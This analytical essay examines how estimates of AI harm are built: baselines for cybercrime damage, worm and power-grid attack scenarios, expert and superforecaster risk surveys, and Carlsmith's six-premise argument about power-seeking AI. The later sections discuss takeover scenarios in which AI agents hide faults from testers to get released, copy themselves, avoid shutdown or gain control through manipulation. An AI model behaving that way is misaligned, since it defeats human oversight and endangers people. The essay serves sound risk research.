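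The estimate for individuals uses a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen and colleagues. Losses from six types of crime averaged $49 a person across the whole sample. Adjusting for inflation, dividing by 30% (the six types' share of all cybercrime against individuals), and scaling up to all American adults and then to the world gives about $207 billion. The published table lists the share as 14%, although the formula beneath it divides by 30%. Using 14% would raise losses to individuals to about $440 billion and the total from about $500 billion to about $740 billion.

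Extrapolating from a survey magnifies its errors and outliers. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49, and only about 108 people, or 1.1% of the sample, had lost money to it. If every respondent counts equally, each dollar that one person reports losing adds about $420,000 to the world total. Someone who typed $100,000 instead of $1,000 would add about $42 billion. In the British survey, one more firm with a £1 million loss would add about $140 billion. Survey weights change these figures and reduce the effect of a large firm, but they don't remove the problem. The British government warns against extrapolating its cost data.

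Missing an outlier makes an estimate too low. The British survey obtained cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, and it defines "large" as 250 or more employees, while a few companies have over 100,000. If most of the damage falls on a few very large companies, a sample without any of them will give too low an average, and a sample that happens to include one may give a figure that is far too high.

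Lukosiute and colleagues based their defence figure on market research estimates and an assumption, not on a survey. Three firms put worldwide security spending in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion, in reports that were too expensive for the researchers to buy. The researchers took $200 billion as a rough midpoint and assumed that half of it paid for responding to attacks, which the business figure already covers.

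### What 20% more crime would add

| Baseline | 0.2% more | 2% more | 20% more | Increase needed to add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| $10.5 trillion | $21 billion | $210 billion | $2.1 trillion | 1% |

The Cybersecurity Ventures figure is about 100 times the low end of GovAI's own interval. AI would have to double cybercrime to add $100 billion a year to the lower baseline, but a 1% increase would add the same amount to the higher one. Two people could therefore agree on how much AI helps criminals and still disagree by a factor of 100 about the damage.

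Lukosiute and colleagues leave the size of AI's effect to later research, so none of the percentages is a forecast. They do consider 20% a fairly modest rise that could come from making existing kinds of attack more efficient. Their calculation assumes that every part of the baseline grows by the same percentage. If losses and response costs rose by 20% while spending on defence stayed the same, the increase would be $80 billion. Losses and response costs would have to rise by 25% for the increase to reach $100 billion.

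A 20% rise in losses would be hard to detect in the data. It would move the central estimate from $500 billion to $600 billion, well inside an interval that runs to $1 trillion. The trend could still be measured if the errors stayed the same each year, but in cybercrime data they change. If victims who used to report 10% of their losses began to report 12%, the FBI's total would rise by 20% without any additional crime. The mix of crimes also shifts quickly, and cryptocurrency and investment fraud have grown a great deal since the 2020 survey. Even a perfect count of losses would not separate AI's contribution from other causes.

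For these reasons, Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in how many people scam operations employ. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether AI's effect had passed a chosen level.

### The effect of AI on defence

The table shows gross damage, before any benefit from defenders' use of AI. Suppose AI increases attackers' takings by 20%, and AI-based defences prevent 15% of the losses that would otherwise follow. Then 1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02, and the $400 billion of losses and response costs rises by only $8 billion. If the defences prevent 20% instead, the total falls by $16 billion, so a fairly small change in the assumption about defence turns a cost into a saving. But GovAI's definition also counts spending on the new defences as damage, so $20 billion of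 extra security spending would outweigh that saving.

Timing also affects the estimate. Halstead and Righetti expect models that are better at finding and exploiting software flaws to increase the risk from worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves) for between two weeks and three months after release, while users are still installing fixes. After that, the risk could rise or fall, because developers can use the same models to remove flaws before they sell new software. Large companies in rich countries buy most of the world's security, so small firms, hospitals and poorer countries may face the new attacks without the new defences. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is optimistic about what AI can do for American defences but warns that the improvement will not happen automatically.

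### A $100 billion attack on the power grid

Other estimates concern a single enormous attack. In GovAI's July 2026 report *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the most disruptive recorded cyberattack on a grid.

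Van der Merwe considers two methods: physically damaging critical equipment, and setting off a cascading blackout and then keeping the power off. He finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make either easy. The main constraint is organisational, since the attackers would have to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

He therefore advises against using this scenario to trigger costly measures designed specifically for it. AI that enabled low-skilled attackers to do all this would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but outside open conflict, possible retaliation or escalation seems to deter them. It is therefore unclear how much AI assistance would change the risk. Attacks that cause $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier, and he thinks they may be a more useful threshold.

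A well-known 2015 scenario involves a similar number of people but a much larger loss. The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies imagined an attack that cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, has called the scenario plausible.

| Blackout | People affected | Economic loss | Loss per person |
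|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada, 2003 (actual, not a cyberattack) | 50 million | Under $10 billion | Under $200 |
| GovAI scenario | 100 million | $100 billion | $1,000 |
| Lloyd's scenario | 93 million | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | $2,600 to over $10,700 |

The 2003 figures come from Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, who doubts that doubling the number of people affected could multiply the loss by more than 24, even allowing for inflation and greater dependence on technology. His comparison leaves out how long the power is off, and a longer blackout does more harm per person. The lowest Lloyd's figure is more than double GovAI's for slightly fewer people, so much of the difference between them must come from assumptions about duration and how far the disruption spreads through the economy.

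Johansmeyer also notes that no cyber incident has cost more than $40 billion before adjusting for inflation, and that all cyber catastrophes since 1998 together cost about $326 billion. Halstead and Righetti distrust the older figures in his data, some of which come from mi2g, and say he picks the higher number where sources conflict. Those errors would make past attacks look worse than they were, so correcting them would strengthen his case.

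The short record weakens his argument. Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's used a benchmark of 1 in 200 for the likelihood of its scenario. If that is a yearly probability, there was an 87% chance of seeing no such attack in 27 years. The threat may also be changing. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes a senior US energy official who says the expanding grid gives adversaries more to attack.

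### Worms, where the baseline decides the answer

Halstead and Righetti model worms that encrypt or destroy data. They start from the two most damaging examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. They put the cost of WannaCry at $1 billion to $4 billion and that of NotPetya at about $10 billion. Either could have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that a researcher activated after seven hours. If it had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another 13 hours on unprotected machines, and each infection had cost the same, the damage would have come to $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject that extrapolation because defenders would have reacted, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. They settle on roughly $100 billion for the worst case in 2017, partly because another set of Lloyd's scenarios ranges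 from $85 billion to $193 billion.

Their model multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the damage from an attack. It compares today's risk with a scenario in which anyone can download an AI that has no safeguards and enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of attack code within three months. In that scenario, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

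They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The experts' median for expected worm damage in 2026 was $15 billion without the AI advance and $67 billion with it. The superforecasters' median was $10 billion without it and $33 billion with it. But worms that caused at least $1 billion of damage have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. Halstead and Righetti call the survey's baselines implausible.

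The experts expect an increase of $52 billion. If the risk still multiplied by 4.5 but started from the historical average of $1 billion, the increase would be $3.5 billion, which is within the model's range. The baseline is inflated partly because the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026. If we take $3 trillion as a typical value in that range, this answer alone adds $3 billion to expected damage, three times the historical average.

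Respondents completed the survey before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that proved far better than its predecessors at writing working attack code. The median expert expected the scenario's AI advance to come in the early 2030s. Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast conservative, although at the time of writing they did not think any freely available model had met the scenario's condition.

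### A year's crime and a single incident

Lukosiute and colleagues observe that 0.2% more cybercrime would add $1 billion in damage, the amount in California's SB 53. The arithmetic is correct, but SB 53 counts only single incidents, and at the FBI's average of about $19,000 a complaint, $1 billion represents more than 50,000 complaints. Their comparison of 20% more cybercrime with company thresholds of around $100 billion has the same problem, because those thresholds also mostly concern single events. They acknowledge the mismatch and argue that ignoring cumulative harm leaves a blind spot. That is a good reason to write a threshold for cumulative harm, but a single-event threshold still does not apply to a year's total damage.

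Annual figures can also make a catastrophe look small. Another NotPetya would cause ten times the damage in California's threshold but add only 2% to a year's cybercrime losses, far too little to notice in the total. The Lloyd's blackout would cost at least $243 billion, but with a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, its expected annual cost is about $1.2 billion.

To compare AI's effect with a single-incident threshold, an analyst has to estimate how often one incident exceeds it. By Halstead and Righetti's count, two worm incidents have each caused $1 billion or more of damage since 2009, a rate of about 13% a year. If AI led to 20% more attacks of every size, the rate would rise to nearly 16%. The same 20% increase would add $100 billion to GovAI's yearly damage total.

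Yearly totals are more relevant to the EU's code of practice, which lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" among the risks that companies must assess. Lukosiute and colleagues think this wording could cover a large increase in smaller attacks. Under that reading, a company needs a baseline for all cybercrime, and choosing $100 billion or $10.5 trillion could change its damage estimate more than anything it learns from testing its model.

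## Where do the published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from?

Published probabilities that AI will kill a large part of humanity come from surveys and forecasting panels because, unlike with cybercrime, there are no past losses to start from. The probabilities depend on whom researchers ask, which event they describe and how they combine the answers.

### One panel, two very different events

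The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month. The panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Since a survey covers several topics, a forecast for the year 2100 may get only a few minutes' thought, compared with the roughly five hours Righetti suggested for reviewing his model.

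In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 62% from experts, 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. The death threshold is close to the one in California's law, though the damage threshold is a hundred times higher. Panelists most often expected the event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, but a single airliner crash caused by an AI system would also count.

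The institute also asked about a far worse event, in which AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population that is over 800 million people. These were conditional forecasts. In the "slow" scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and in the "rapid" scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

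| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. An advocate could cite either 62% or 1% from this survey as the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

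### What the two scenarios can show

Comparing the rows shows how much more dangerous the panelists expect a world of rapid progress to be. It does not show how much slowing AI down through policy would reduce the danger, because the two worlds may differ in other ways.

A forecaster could give exactly the panel's median answers, 10% for the rapid scenario and 2% for the slow one, and still believe that slowing AI would not reduce the risk. Suppose she sees an even chance of an intense rivalry between the United States and China, with a 90% chance of rapid AI progress if the rivalry occurs and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Suppose she also puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 11% with the rivalry and 1% without it, however fast AI advances. Her answers would then be 10% and 2%, because the rivalry is more likely in the rapid scenario.

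The panelists' written reasons suggest that they had a causal effect in mind. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Their forecasts of catastrophe from any cause provide a rough check. In the rapid scenario, the median by 2100 is 15% for any cause and 10% for AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the slow scenario, the median for AI is 2%, and the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5%. A dangerous rivalry should also make nuclear war more likely, so the risk from other causes should be higher in the rapid scenario, but it is about the same in both. The check is weak, however, because subtracting one median from another does not necessarily give the median for the remaining causes. Some panelists also think AI will play a part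 in almost every path to catastrophe, and they may have counted a nuclear war that AI helped to start as an AI catastrophe.

Neither row is an overall probability. To get one, an analyst has to weight each scenario by its own chance of happening:

P(catastrophe) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe, given that scenario)

The panel's first report said the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but the institute had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. If 23% were the right weight for the rapid scenario, and every other future carried only the slow scenario's risk, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8%. But suppose, to adapt titotal's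 example, that an expert thinks 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid and 20% would choose it even if it weren't. If she answers 23%, she thinks rapid progress has only about a 4% chance, and the overall risk falls to 2.3%. The institute corrected its report, but nobody knows how many panelists had mistakenly given their own probability of rapid progress.

The panel's cybercrime forecast has a similar problem, so it does not supply the estimate of AI's effect that Lukosiute and colleagues declined to make. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, a difference of 52%. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so the experts expect them to more than double even in the slow scenario. Criminals have AI in both scenarios, so the 52% reflects only the difference between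 slow and rapid progress, and the increase over a world without AI could be larger.

### How far a definition can move the number

Much more alarming figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. From a list of 24 risks, the experts took those within their expertise and, for each, divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. If companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, the average probability of "catastrophic" harm, the highest level, is at least 10% for 18 of the risks, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. Even with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, it is at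 least 5% for all 24.

LEAP's experts put the probability of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%. The Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is 22 to 270 times higher.

Saeri and colleagues define "catastrophic" much more broadly. Their scale has ten columns for different types of harm. More than 1 million deaths is catastrophic, but so is a financial loss of $100 billion, a "global loss of privacy" or the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, which displays the results, experts were to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it meets the threshold in any one column, and some thresholds are far easier to meet than others. If each death is valued at $10 million, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000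 deaths, a hundredth of the threshold for physical harm.

The harm also doesn't have to come from one incident. GovAI estimates that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year. If AI-assisted fraud raised that by 4% for five years, the added damage would total $100 billion, which an expert who read the scale literally could count as a catastrophe. During testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

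LEAP shows how much the definition of a catastrophe can change the estimate when the respondents stay the same. Its median expert thought that if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happens by 2050, there is a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% probability that such an event happens by 2050 gives about 15.5%. For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030, the same group gave 0.08% to 1%. That is about 16 to 190 times lower, although the deadline is also a year earlier. On a logarithmic scale, this difference is about nine tenths of the gap between LEAP and the Delphi study.

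This comparison is only approximate, because the Delphi study requires many more than 50 deaths but also accepts political and social harms. LEAP's experts gave 15.5% to all AI-caused events above a low threshold, while the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a single risk. Harms such as loss of privacy could account for part of this difference, but the choice of experts and the use of averages instead of medians probably account for more.

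The 24 percentages also can't be added up. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 71%. If the same few disasters accounted for all the risks, the chance could be little more than 12%, which is what the experts gave the largest risks when they assumed pragmatic measures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

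### Who answers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put experts and superforecasters in the same contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast for four months in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Forecasts for dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for distant questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages effort but can't show whether the group is wrong.

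| Median forecast in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| The same event: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| The same event: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The roughly 30 AI experts in the table thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Of all the tournament's experts, including those on other subjects, 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement treats extinction risks as a priority. This makes the experts a poor sample of AI researchers in general, but it doesn't make them wrong, since people who study a danger and conclude that it is serious may well seek out others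 who agree.

LEAP used the same death toll four years later with a larger and more varied group of experts. Their median probability for 2100 was 10% assuming rapid AI progress and 2% assuming slow progress, both below the 12% from 2022. AI had advanced enormously in between, so the figures are most likely lower because the institute asked different experts.

Surveys with more self-selection give far higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risks in February 2026.

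In that survey, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers note that people who work on these risks have mostly already concluded that the risks deserve attention. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median was in the 40–60% range before the speakers began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers had given a median of 5% in response to nearly the same question.

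That 5% comes from the largest of these exercises, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023 and published in 2024. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or about 15%, replied. Because most did not reply, critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, which by itself shows only that about 7.5% of the people contacted think so.

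In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives good reasons to think the bias is much smaller than that. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when they were asked about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to reply, but only about 10% of respondents said AI safety was a particular interest.

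The Delphi study has less protection against this problem. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field.

Surveying language models instead of people does not avoid the problem of choosing respondents. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and got answers of about 10%. The models' training text includes discussions of these same surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

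### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Respondents who got the broadest version estimated the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for the second version, which added a limit of 100 years. It was 10% for the third, which counted only disasters that result from human inability to control AI, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine, and respondents who saw that version had no broader question to compare it with.

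The share of researchers who gave a chance "greater than 10 percent" also varied, from 41.2% to 51.4%, according to a passage from the survey paper quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The quoted phrase presumably means 10% or more, since with a median of 10% no more than half could have answered higher.

A test on members of the public found a far larger effect. When researchers asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% believe the risk is anywhere near that small. She argues that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt obliged to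 write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher answers. Her argument is convincing against a millionfold error but less so against a threefold or fivefold one, and changing the wording in the survey of AI researchers made a twofold difference.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to asking about extinction at all, because they think asking promotes the idea. Grace replies that people had often assumed nobody in the field was worried, and that only a survey could show otherwise. She also concedes that the question mixes extinction with disempowerment, and that some respondents seem to have had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Headlines about a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstate what respondents said.

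### The spread behind a median

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 40%. Their median is 1% and their mean is 13.7%. Some analysts convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean and convert back, which gives 1.9%. All three methods are defensible, but the mean depends heavily on the highest forecast.

Most of LEAP's published figures are medians, while the Delphi study's are means, which accounts for part of the difference between them. If nine experts in ten gave a risk a 1% chance and the tenth gave it 95%, the median would be 1% and the mean 10.4%. In the AI Impacts survey, answers to the broadest question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

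According to a reader's comment on the safety leaders' survey, AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave widely varying probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. For the two groups combined, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The commentator Richard Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, the median was 10% and another quarter gave 25% or more. His conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is slightly overstated, because three quarters of those researchers put the risk at 1% or higher. Still, no single number from such a survey represents what experts as a group think.

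### A debate that changed few minds

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. During the project, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

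They discussed extinction or an almost permanent collapse, such as world output staying below $1 trillion a year for a million years. An AI takeover that killed billions of people but left several million alive in a rich, machine-run economy might not have counted as either.

The institute found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other, and their different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates, or one percentage point out of 20.

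The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. A good part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and whether humanity would recover. The rest came from differences in outlook. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted such arguments as a guide to the future.

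Because the institute chose these 22 people for their disagreement, their medians don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. The small effect of the 2030 questions is the more useful result. By the participants' own account, several more years of evidence would leave most of the gap in place. (Whether either group's record of accuracy should count for more is a separate question, which requires forecasts that have already come due.)

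### Do the forecasts already assume new rules?

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the debate. Three of them explained that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. These forecasters seem to have expected that attention to make people safer.

LEAP's panelists may have done the same. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists also doubted that any catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules first. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research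 Institute did not count this as restricting an initial release, because the models were already on the market.

Suppose an expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 21% without strong rules and 1% with them, and that governments are 80% likely to adopt them. Her overall forecast is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%, or 5%. An opponent of rules might cite her 5% as evidence that they are unnecessary, although it is low only because she expects them. One of Hanania's readers makes this objection to citing low forecasts against regulation. Supporters who took 5% as the risk without rules would also underestimate the benefit of rules, crediting them with removing at most five percentage points of risk when she thinks they remove twenty.

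Saeri and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking for two sets of answers. With pragmatic measures, the probability of catastrophic harm fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between AI developers. But they described the measures in a single sentence, and acknowledged that experts may have imagined quite different policies. Williams and colleagues were more specific in their biorisk survey, naming the safeguards and asking for the risk with them in place. To estimate the effect of a particular bill, a forecaster would need to see its provisions and give probabilities with and without it, holding everything else the same.

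## What happens when an estimate multiplies a chain of uncertain steps?

Most surveys ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe as a single number. The alternative is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply the estimates, as Righetti's six-input model does for bioterrorism. Readers can then see which step they disagree with, but multiplying can distort the result, sometimes by a factor of ten.

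### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith gave the standard example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. His argument concerns the "advanced agents" in the table, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as hacking, research and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

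| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some agents in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
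| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The 40% for the fifth premise is the chance of disempowerment once AI has done $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He thinks humanity might well regain control after harm on that scale. He is also unsure about the third premise, partly because he expects testing to reveal many faults before release. An AI that hid its faults to get released would need fairly specific goals and would have to escape detection.

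Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable". Low values for every premise give about 1%, and high values give about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Raising each of the first five by only a seventh (from 65% to 74%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) gives 10%. Someone who now considers the first premise certain and accepts his other values would get 7.9%. The 5% is one person's judgment in 2021, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a current forecast.

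### How extra steps push an estimate down

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump passed four, prediction markets put his chance at 74%, while Silver's two remaining stages implied 25%. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he called *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*.

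Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply probabilities without properly assuming that the earlier steps have happened. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver was probably still picturing the Trump of 2015 when he judged the later stages. A Trump who had reached those stages would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver believed.

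People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that a market price of about 75% implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention, figures that would have sounded overconfident at the time. If an event with a 74% chance is split into six equally likely steps, each step has a 95% chance, and if it is split into 24, each has nearly 99%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step would get at most 53% with six steps and 8% with 24. The analyst chooses the number of steps, so a sceptic can lower the result by listing more of them.

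Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning altogether, and *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* calls Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work an "egregious" example. This advice goes too far, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct if the probabilities are right, and an event that needs several things to happen is often unlikely. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that Silver's approach would have worked well for earlier outsiders, such as Herman Cain, who led briefly and then faded.

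Reluctance to give extreme answers can also make an estimate too high when one of the steps is nearly impossible. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and, to avoid sounding overconfident, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will erupt in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is 700 times too high. One such step in a chain would inflate the whole product by the same factor. When the steps are nearly certain, avoiding extremes makes the product too low.

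Carlsmith discusses these biases and rewrites his argument with three premises. He gives them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But he deliberately kept his answers consistent across the versions, so the agreement is weak evidence that he avoided bias.

### Superforecasters on the same six steps

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median estimates.

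| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe agents much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The largest disagreement is therefore about whether people could stop AI systems that had started to seek power. Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as mostly a question of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise their product for all six premises to 0.5%.

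The superforecasters' median probability that all six premises were true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. This gap may reflect the multiple stage fallacy, but it can also arise when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose the first of three forecasters gives two steps 20% and 90%, the second gives them 90% and 20%, and the third gives both 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. The results differ because the first two forecasters doubt different steps.

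Carlsmith did not lower his estimate much in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

Multiplying the steps of one route gives the probability of that route. If the same catastrophe can happen in other ways, the total is higher:

P(catastrophe) = P(all the steps happen) + P(catastrophe without all the steps)

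Carlsmith accepts that multiplying his estimates gives a lower bound, even for the risk from power-seeking AI alone. Researchers might build dangerous agents out of curiosity, without strong incentives, and less capable systems than the ones he describes might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His step requiring $1 trillion in damage is also weak, because an AI might gain control quietly, by legal means or manipulation, and do little visible damage first.

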